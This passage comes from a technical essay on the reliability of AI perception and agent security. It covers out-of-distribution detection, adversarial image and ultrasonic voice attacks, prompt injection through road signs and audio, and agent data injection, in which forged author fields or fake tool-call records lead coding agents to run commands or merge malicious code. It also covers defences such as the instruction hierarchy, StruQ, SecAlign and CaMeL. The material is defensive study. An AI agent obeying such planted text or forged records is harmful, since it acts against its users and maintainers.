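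This score is the negative of the position gate's $d^2$, with distance measured to the nearest class instead of to a predicted position. One variant, relative Mahalanobis, compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole. Another, the nearest-neighbour score, uses the distance to individual training examples.

### Benchmark results

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar images into "far" sets, which are easier to tell from the training data, and "near" sets, which are harder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared about 40 methods by AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC used for text detectors above. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. ImageNet-1K contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

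| Score | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |

Energy scores outperform probability scores only on the far sets, and plain Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on near ImageNet images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector for CIFAR-100 photographs reaches an AUROC of 99.97% on handwritten digits, a far set, but 84.19% on CIFAR-10 photographs, a near set.

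Because a deployed system uses a single threshold, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, which papers usually call FPR@95. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images refused, and the two figures can't be compared.

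Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a new near set from mislabelled ImageNet images. They examined 2,597 images that a relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. They kept the 655 that showed something identifiable outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. The table gives their results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested.

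| Unfamiliar images | Group | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% |

Each figure comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set, but an engineer has to choose one detector in advance. The figures can also understate performance on several of the older sets, which contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes, because a detector that correctly accepts those images is marked wrong. The new set is harder than a random sample of near images, since its images had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. Even so, a detector that rejects 99% of strange plants but only a third of these images offers little protection against mistakes that a person might also make.

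No score is best for every network and test set. *DAVIS* (Hassan, 2026) reports that energy has a higher average AUROC than probability with DenseNet-121 (87.5% against 82.7%) but a lower one with EfficientNet-b0 (75.6% against 82.5%). ASH-S, a method that prunes and rescales the network's internal signals, falls from 92.7% with DenseNet-121 to 54.9% with EfficientNet-b0. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that with a third network, Swin-T, probability made fewer errors than nearest-neighbour distance on SSB-hard but more on the other four test sets.

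A more accurate classifier isn't reliably better at detecting unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the ResNet-50 network. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. Some training methods that raise accuracy also compress the feature space, which increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

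### Why near misses are hard

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't solve the problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data. Scores based on probability measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose, and scores based on distance measure whether the input's features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input is unlike the training data. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so it may ignore whatever makes a new object different.

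In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. In a second experiment, a simple classifier was trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not have the unfamiliar ones beforehand. Even this classifier couldn't cleanly separate the two groups in the harder sets.

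The results for vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, are more encouraging. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave several of these models a list of things outside the 1,000 classes and rejected any image that matched the list better than the classes. When another language model generated the names on the list, the best version still accepted 51.3% of the new set. When the list contained the correct names, the share fell to 6.0%. These models evidently retain enough detail to recognise objects outside the classes, but someone has to name those objects in advance. A car's developers would therefore have to list the strange objects it might meet, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

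### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can make small changes to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person notices nothing. One standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error $J$:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every pixel close to its original value. The steps can continue after the predicted label has changed, pushing the wrong class's logit far above the others. The altered image then has a high top probability and a low energy, as a familiar image is expected to have.

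In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors on adversarially altered images. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K and pixel changes of at most 4/255 of the full range, the AUROC was 4.08% for the probability score and 0.12% for the energy score, compared with 50% for guessing. In nearly every comparison, the energy score ranked the altered image as more familiar than an untouched one. Mahalanobis distance detected this attack almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.95%, but its AUROC was only 49.18% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

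These attacks targeted the classifier, but someone who knows the detector can target the score by searching for an image whose features lie close to a class average. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis score, tried this with full access to the detector's parameters and concluded that the detector was robust. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) disagreed, because the detector averages each map of features into one number and so discards much of the image. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a typical input of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values to 2,048 features. Very different images can therefore have almost the same features, and a distance computed from those features can't separate them.

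*Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, reports that relative Mahalanobis distance and training on altered images improve resistance to attacks. Neither solves the basic problem, because an out-of-distribution score measures how closely an input resembles the training data, and an attacker can craft an input to resemble it.

### What a vehicle or robot does after a refusal

A program that only sorts photographs can return "unknown" and wait, but a vehicle has to keep acting. It therefore needs a run-time monitor, a program that checks the perception model during operation and starts a fallback when the model's output seems unreliable.

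The mildest fallback is to use another sensor. Lidar can detect an object 30 metres ahead without identifying it, which is enough to avoid hitting it. The vehicle can also slow down, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 10 metres from half that speed. Stopping completely suits a warehouse robot better than a car in a motorway lane or a drone in flight. A remote operator can also identify what the camera shows, but may need several seconds to answer, so the vehicle has to be in a safe state while it waits.

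A monitor can't start one of these fallbacks on every refused frame, because at 30 frames per second, a threshold that wrongly refuses 5% of familiar frames produces 1.5 false refusals a second. Suppose the monitor waits for five refusals in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly refusing all five frames in a given run would be $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million, which is one false alarm in roughly 30 hours of driving. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because consecutive frames look alike and a frame that confuses the detector is usually followed by another. Waiting for five frames also takes a sixth of a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels about 3.3 metres.

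*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) aims to increase safety without making the perception system less available. It evaluates its monitor on hazardous perception errors instead of counting all errors equally. Hazardous errors are a better target than unfamiliar inputs, because a model may handle an unusual lorry well and then miss an ordinary pedestrian. An out-of-distribution score would flag the lorry instead of the pedestrian. How many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one collision depends on the harm each kind of error causes.

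In road vehicles, this work falls under ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't cope with the situation. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) cites the June 2022 edition. A later specification, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in road vehicles more generally. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or an unusual load on a lorry, that expose a weakness in the design. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research that derives safety requirements for learned perception from these conditions, and stresses the need for test scenarios covering different weather, seasons and times of day. A run-time monitor can complement this testing by responding to conditions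 that the engineers did not foresee.

### Wake words

Voice assistants have long used a score and a threshold to decide which sounds to admit. A small detector on the device scores how closely the most recent sound resembles a phrase such as "OK Google", and the device starts processing a request only if the score is high enough. This detector accepts only that phrase, whereas an out-of-distribution detector accepts any input that resembles the perception model's training data.

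The detector has to be very selective because it listens constantly. If it scores ten overlapping stretches of sound per second, it makes 864,000 decisions a day. At one false acceptance per 100,000 decisions, the assistant would wake by accident about nine times a day. Designers can add a second, larger model that checks the recording, either on the device or on the company's servers. If that model wrongly passes one in twenty accidental triggers, the assistant wakes by accident about three times a week. Genuine requests must also pass both models, so if each accepts 98% of them, about 4% are rejected. Running the second model on a server also sends some accidental recordings out of the home before they can be rejected.

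Detecting a wake word shows that the phrase was produced but doesn't identify the speaker, so an assistant that relies on it alone gives everyone within earshot the same authority, including people on television. In June 2014, an actor in a Microsoft advertisement gave a voice command to an Xbox, and consoles in viewers' living rooms responded. In January 2017, a news presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, which set off orders on viewers' devices. In both cases the devices detected the phrase correctly but didn't check who was speaking. Recognizing the owner's voice can add that check, but a recording or a good imitation may pass it.

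A command can also reach the microphone without anyone in the room hearing it. An attacker uses the speech signal $m(t)$ to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency $f$ above the range of human hearing:

$$s(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f t)$$

A microphone's response is slightly nonlinear, so its output includes a small multiple of $s(t)^2$. Because $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, the squared signal contains

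$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\big)$$

The middle term is the original speech, shifted back to audible frequencies. A filter that removes ultrasound after the microphone can't block the command, because the microphone has already converted it to those frequencies. Designers can use a microphone that responds less to ultrasound, or check for the distortion that the $m(t)^2$ term produces.

### Instructions on signs and in sound

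Models that combine vision or hearing with language may take instructions from familiar inputs, which a familiarity score isn't designed to detect. For example, training data contains plenty of printed roadside signs, but a vision-language model that decides what a vehicle does next may treat the words on a sign as an instruction, which is indirect prompt injection through a camera.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on systems that land drones, drive cars and track objects from the air. The attacker can query the model and knows its general instructions, but has no access to its internals or to the vehicle's software. The researchers' method searches for effective wording, colour, font, size and position. It optimises each sign over several images of a scene, so that the sign also works on frames the attacker hasn't seen.

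In simulation, the attack's highest success rates were 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for drone landing. On a real robotic vehicle, its highest success rate was at least 87%. A few failed attacks don't show that a model is safe, because in one driving example the model correctly stopped for pedestrians when the attacker displayed a sign, but drove on when the same words appeared in different colours.

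The model's text output determined what the vehicle did, and no separate check established whether the words in the scene had any authority. Telling the model to ignore all writing would remove this vulnerability, but the model would then ignore roadworks signs too. A more practical fix is to limit what writing can change, so that a sign may, for example, lower the speed or close a lane but may not override an obstacle detector that reports a person on the crossing. Burbano and colleagues call for filters, better training and defences with provable guarantees.

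Attackers can use sound in a similar way against models that take audio directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter only the audio and neither sees nor controls the user's instructions. In an online meeting with an AI note-taker, any participant can supply altered audio through their microphone. An agent such as OpenClaw may also fetch a recording from a web page or message. The sender may be approved and the file valid, and the attacker tries to hide the added instruction from the user.

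Wake-word detection doesn't help against audio injection, because the user has already asked the model to listen to the whole recording. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) tests defensive system prompts, including one that instructs the model to identify the main speaker, disregard background noise and ask for clarification if voices overlap. That prompt may help with sounds like a running tap or a cricket, but when the injected audio is speech, the model still has to decide which voice matters, and the attacker's can be the clearest in the recording.

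## Training the model to judge what it reads

When the maintainer asks the agent to reproduce the crash, the agent has to run steps that a stranger wrote. Suppose one of those steps sends the project's passwords to an outside address. It could get past the sender check and the filters, because the maintainer started the agent and the step looks like part of the report. A model that understands the whole report could notice that opening "résumé.txt" has nothing to do with passwords.

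The best argument for training the model itself is that the model has the maintainer's request, the results of earlier steps and a description of each tool, so it can judge whether an instruction serves the task. A fixed rule against all outside instructions would also block the ones the user wants followed. Training also helps people who never set up a filter or an allowlist, because every agent built on the model gets the improvement.

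### Marking outside text

The simplest method needs no training. Software marks the beginning and end of any outside text with delimiters, which are characters or tags, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as material to work on. An attacker who knows the closing tag can write it in the middle of a bug report, so that the rest of the report appears to come from someone else. Software can prevent this by generating a new random tag for each request.

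In a long document, the opening tag may be thousands of tokens behind the sentence the model is reading. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, can mark outside text throughout. In one version, software replaces every space in the text with an unusual character. In another, it converts the text to Base64, a way of writing data with 64 characters. Encoded text is hard to mistake for a direct instruction, but the model has to decode it, and weaker models make errors when they do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences, along with hardened system prompts.

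Software can only mark text that it knows came from outside. If a user copies an email into the chat, the email arrives as part of the user's message. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists as a known problem that the model follows instructions inside text a user pasted, and it advises developers to mark such text.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

A marker works better if the model has been trained to understand what the marker means. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

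The researchers created training examples in which instructions of different ranks either agree or conflict. To create examples of agreement, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer the complete request. When the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

Training examples for the maintenance agent might look like this:

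| Maintainer's request | Contents of the bug report | Rewarded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the crash | Three steps that reproduce it | Run the three steps |
| Reproduce the crash | The same steps and a request for an approval label | Run the three steps and leave the labels alone |
| Summarise the report | Three steps that reproduce the crash | Describe the steps without running them |

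A model trained only to resist attacks might learn to ignore anything in a report that looks like an instruction, and would then fail to reproduce the crash. The top and bottom rows contain the same report but reward different behaviour, so the model has to learn that the right behaviour depends on the maintainer's request. OpenAI's original version avoided this difficulty by having the model ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. That is safer, but it removes much of the reason to rely on the model's judgement.

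A fixed set of examples also teaches the model only about attacks that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, with the aim of strengthening resistance to malicious instructions while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks. A simplified reward with both aims would be

$$R = T - \lambda A$$

where $T$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, $A$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much a successful attack costs. Without $T$, the agent could earn the highest possible reward by doing nothing.

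### Separate channels for instructions and data

Other researchers have tried to give language models something closer to the parameterised query that protects databases. StruQ, a method from 2024, uses reserved tokens to separate the prompt from the data. Software deletes any imitation of these tokens from the data, so an outsider can't close the data section early. The researchers fine-tune the model to respond correctly to the prompt, both on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction planted in the data.

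SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping team, also shows the model the wrong response. Each example has an input $x$ that contains a planted instruction, a good response $y_w$ that does the real task and a bad response $y_l$ that obeys the planted text. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

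Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. StruQ directly raises only the probability of the good response, whereas SecAlign also penalises the mistake an attacker wants.

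ASIDE, from 2025, changes how the model represents the text. A language model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before doing anything else with it, and "delete" normally gets the same vector whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it. ASIDE rotates the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. Since

$$(a, b) \cdot (-b, a) = -ab + ab = 0$$

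the two versions of a word are perpendicular, and the model can tell them apart at every token. The software decides which tokens to rotate from the channel they arrived in, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by choosing different words.

None of these methods gives a language model the guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database. Reserved tokens and rotated vectors make the origin of text clearer, but the model still has to learn how to treat text from each origin, and it may make mistakes on text unlike its training examples.

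### Attack rates for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers agents that write code and operate a computer, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Cheaper models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

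Published rates for Opus 5 come from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Schneier (2026) quotes them from Anthropic's system card in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI used attacks from the same competitions to test GPT-6 Astra. The older results in the table come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported in two VentureBeat articles, an unsigned one on Opus 4.6 and *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

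| Model (2026 release) | Setting | Product safeguards | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Web browser | Off | 1 | 31.5% |
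| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | On | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan | Not given | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Not given | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan | On | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed more than one time in six on a graphical interface. An engineer therefore can't apply a failure rate measured on code to an agent that clicks through web pages.

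Product safeguards can also make a larger difference than a new generation of training. They cut the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent by a factor of 63. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Because that result is for Anthropic's own software, which adds safeguards around the model, it is strong evidence for the whole product but less so for training alone.

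The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and Astra aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, while OpenAI reported 27.0%. The two companies probably tested different sets of attacks; OpenAI used 1,810 selected from the competitions of early 2026. In Anthropic's own comparison, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which Boris Cherny of Anthropic called "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In OpenAI's, it fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

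The number of attempts has to go with any of these rates. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, Opus 5's per-attempt success rate of $p = 0.002$ would give a 3.0% chance of at least one success in $k = 15$ attempts. The measured rate was 2.0%, probably because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios and repeating the attack elsewhere gains little. The gap is larger for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, independence would make a success almost certain within 200 attempts, yet the attack still failed in about a fifth of cases.

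OpenAI's internal tests, which use attacks from GPT-Red, give a higher estimate of robustness. The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by about 94%. Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. But OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the test attacks may resemble those in training. The competition attacks are a better check because people outside OpenAI wrote them, but they date from before Astra's release, so nobody had adjusted them to its weaknesses.

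In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could open a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions. That result fits the training's aim, which is for the model to read untrusted text without obeying it, but it comes from a single scenario.

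In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 fixed attacks from AgentDojo against an agent using GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with no added defence. Only 0.2% succeeded. Wang, Chen and colleagues had measured a 42.2% success rate against GPT-4o with one attack from the same benchmark, so newer models seem much better at ignoring familiar kinds of planted instructions. However, AgentDojo is public, and developers may have trained on similar attacks.

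### When planted text imitates trusted data

Choi and colleagues then attacked the same agent with a method they call agent data injection, which gives the agent no instruction to obey. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

The method relies on a difference within the material an agent retrieves. When a tool fetches a comment from GitHub, the author's name is trusted data, because GitHub supplies it. The comment's text is untrusted, because the author can write anything. Both reach the model in the same tool result, and only punctuation separates them. If $I$ is the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the planted text, the attack succeeds when

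$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\; D_U \,\|\, D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\; D_U)\big)$$

The left side shows what happened, with the planted text in an untrusted field. The right side shows the model responding as if the text had been in a trusted field.

In the maintenance example, the maintainer might ask the agent to apply the fix that another maintainer suggested in the thread. A stranger posts a comment that imitates the end of one comment and the start of another, with the second maintainer's name on it. The tool returns the thread as JSON and puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside the comment, so a parser treats those marks as ordinary text and finds one comment, from the stranger. The model interprets punctuation by what is likely rather than by fixed rules, and may find two comments, one of them apparently from a maintainer. The parser and the model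 then interpret the same message differently, as the two parts of Android did in the "master key" flaw.

The agent then does what the maintainer asked, but uses the stranger's command to do it. Training the agent to stick to the user's task doesn't prevent this, because the agent is still doing that task.

The imitation doesn't have to be accurate to work. With GPT-5.2, fake records succeeded in 41.8% of JSON tests when they used backslashed quotation marks and in 38.8% when they used dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Completeness mattered more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of JSON tests, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that didn't form a proper record. On simplified web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

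### Attacks on working agents

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on products as well as isolated models. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser turn a web page into a short list of elements numbered in order, which makes the numbers easy to predict. The researchers planted a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews tried to click "Read More" and bought the product instead. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which identifies elements with random codes.

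The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted a forged author name on a GitHub comment and ran the command that came with it. All three were also vulnerable to a false record of their own work. In that attack, a pull request's description imitated a tool call and its result, so that the agent appeared to have already read the code and found it harmless. The agent then merged the real, malicious code without reading it.

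These products ask the user for approval, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome's message showed that the agent wanted to click an element but didn't identify which one. The coding agents showed their reasoning, but it was based on the forged data and made the action look routine. A developer could catch the false review by opening the pull request and checking the code, but this would mean doing the agent's work themselves.

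An attacker also has to know the format of the data the agent receives. Anyone can inspect the format if the program runs on the user's computer. Some formats exist only on the developer's servers, but Choi told The Hacker News that his team got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal them, with varying effort. Choi said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but he knew of no released or planned fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

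### Repairs, and what training could add

The detectors that Choi and colleagues tried were of little use. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, a model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the data injections. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right reason in only one case.

Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted fields worked better, reducing the attack success rate on JSON to 0–3.0%. But it also removed punctuation that web addresses and file paths need, and the models' accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

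A less destructive repair adds a random code to each trusted field name, so that "author" might become "author_k3m8x1", and tells the model to trust only names with the right code. An attacker who can't guess the code can't forge the name. On JSON, this reduced successful attacks to between 0% and 3.0%, with little loss of accuracy for most models, though Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2% to 74.1%. The results for a complete agent were less good:

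| Defence, with GPT-5.2 | Successful data injections | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strict mode, which keeps labels outside the model | 0% | 36.5% |

Most of the attacks that got past the random codes added a fake item to a list. For example, an agent asked for the total of all transactions included a forged one even though it had the wrong code. It looks like training could reduce this failure, since the evidence of forgery was in the model's input and the model didn't use it.

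Choi and colleagues suggest that training, which now teaches models to separate instructions from data, could also teach them to separate trusted data from untrusted data. For example, training could reward the model for naming the real author of a comment that contains a fake record. ASIDE might be extended too, with a different rotation for fields that the software itself supplied. As published, though, StruQ and ASIDE have only one channel for data. All six models in the study date from 2025, and Astra or Opus 5.5 may already do better. The Gray Swan results don't show whether they do, because that test measures whether planted instructions can redirect an agent.

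Training can only help if a forgery looks different from the real thing. Suppose two contexts match token for token, but a maintainer wrote the comment in one and a stranger forged it in the other. The model's output depends only on the tokens, so it is equally likely to run the command in either case, regardless of its training. JSON leaves a trace of the forgery in the backslashes, which a model could learn to notice. The web agents inserted page text without such marks, so a fake button could have the same form as a real one. When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct random code for a web element, the attack's success rates returned to between 60% and 100%. For these formats, the software has to add a mark that outsiders can't copy before developers can train the model to rely on it.

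## Accepting input but limiting what it can cause

Sender checks, filters and training are meant to stop hostile input from influencing the agent. Engineers can instead assume that some will get through and that the model will obey it, then restrict the agent so that obeying does little harm.

An opinion piece from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues that limiting what an agent can do is easier than filtering what it reads. An attacker can disguise an instruction in endless ways, so no list of what to filter can be complete, but whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. For example, if a purchasing agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 and planted text persuades it to approve one for $1.2 million, ordinary code can compare the two numbers and reject the call. The check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the payment, so a new style of attack doesn't require a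 new rule. The piece opposes using a second language model for this check because an attacker could fool that model too.

Someone still has to keep the rules correct. In September 2025, the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An outsider could enter text in a sales enquiry form that made the agent send customer data to an outside server. Salesforce had an allowlist of trusted domains, but one of them had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. O'Reilly's piece uses the case to show that filtering input isn't enough. The case also shows that a limit on actions can fail, since the rules allowed the agent to send data to that domain.

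### Biba's two rules for reading

Kenneth Biba worked out the principle in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military computers already had rules to stop secrets reaching people without clearance. Biba's rules protect trusted data from corruption by less trusted data. Each subject (a program or person that acts) and each object (a file or other item) has an integrity level. If $i(s)$ is the subject's level and $i(o)$ the object's, the strict integrity policy is

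$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } i(o) \ge i(s), \qquad s \text{ may write to } o \text{ only if } i(o) \le i(s)$$

Filters that select by source enforce the rule that a subject can't read anything less trusted than itself. For example, an agent whose minimum integrity level is set to "approved" in GitHub's integrity filtering never sees a stranger's unendorsed report.

Biba's low-water-mark policy allows the read but lowers the subject's level afterwards:

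$$i(s) \leftarrow \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big)$$

The writing rule stays the same. An agent that starts at "approved" and reads a report at "none" falls to "none". It can still add to a list of suggestions at that level but can no longer change a release that users will install. Systems that label data instead of removing it follow this second policy.

The order of events matters under the low-water mark. An agent can publish a release and then read the report, but reading the report first blocks the release. The agent's level can't recover during the session, because the stranger's text is still in the model's context. A new session with an empty context starts at the original level. If the agent carries the text over in notes, the writing rule lets it save them only at its reduced level, so a later session that reads them drops too.

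Ordinary software has used integrity levels for years. Windows Vista ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level, which was meant to stop an attacker who took over the browser from changing system files.

Biba's two policies give data no way to become more trusted. A version number from a stranger's report stays untrusted even after software confirms that the version exists. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this in 1987 with a model based on business accounting. In their model, only certified programs may change important records. A program that takes untrusted input must turn any possible value into a valid item or reject it. For the bug report, such a program could accept "4.2.1" only if it matches an entry in the project's list of releases. It could not check the stranger's account of the crash this way, because there is no list of valid accounts.

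### One model reads and another acts

Under the low-water-mark policy, an agent that sorts reports from strangers would lose most of its powers as soon as it read the first one. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

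Suppose the maintainer asks for a summary of the newest bug report in the team's chat:

1. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches the report.
2. Software stores the report in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable, and software stores the summary in a second variable.
4. The privileged model calls the chat tool with the name of the second variable, and software inserts the summary into the message.

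An instruction hidden in the report reaches only the quarantined model, which can do nothing worse than write a bad summary.

Because planted text stays in an ordinary agent's context, it does the most harm when it arrives early. *AgentSys* measured this on unprotected agents in tasks with four tool calls. Attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth.

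In *AgentSys*'s version of the split, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, before it calls a tool. A temporary worker model then reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. With GPT-4o-mini, this isolation alone reduced successful attacks from 30.66% to 2.19%. But the design doesn't meet Clark and Wilson's standard, because the main agent accepts any reply that parses as a JSON object, and a text field can still contain the attacker's words.

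### CaMeL

Separating the models protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. If the maintainer asks the agent to email the error log to the developer named in the thread, the quarantined model has to find the address. Planted text could make it return someone else's address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes this gap by recording where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains that the privileged model first writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to sort report 412, the program might look like this:

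```
report = read_issue(412)
kind = quarantined_model("What kind of report is this?", report,
                         choices=["bug", "question", "feature"])
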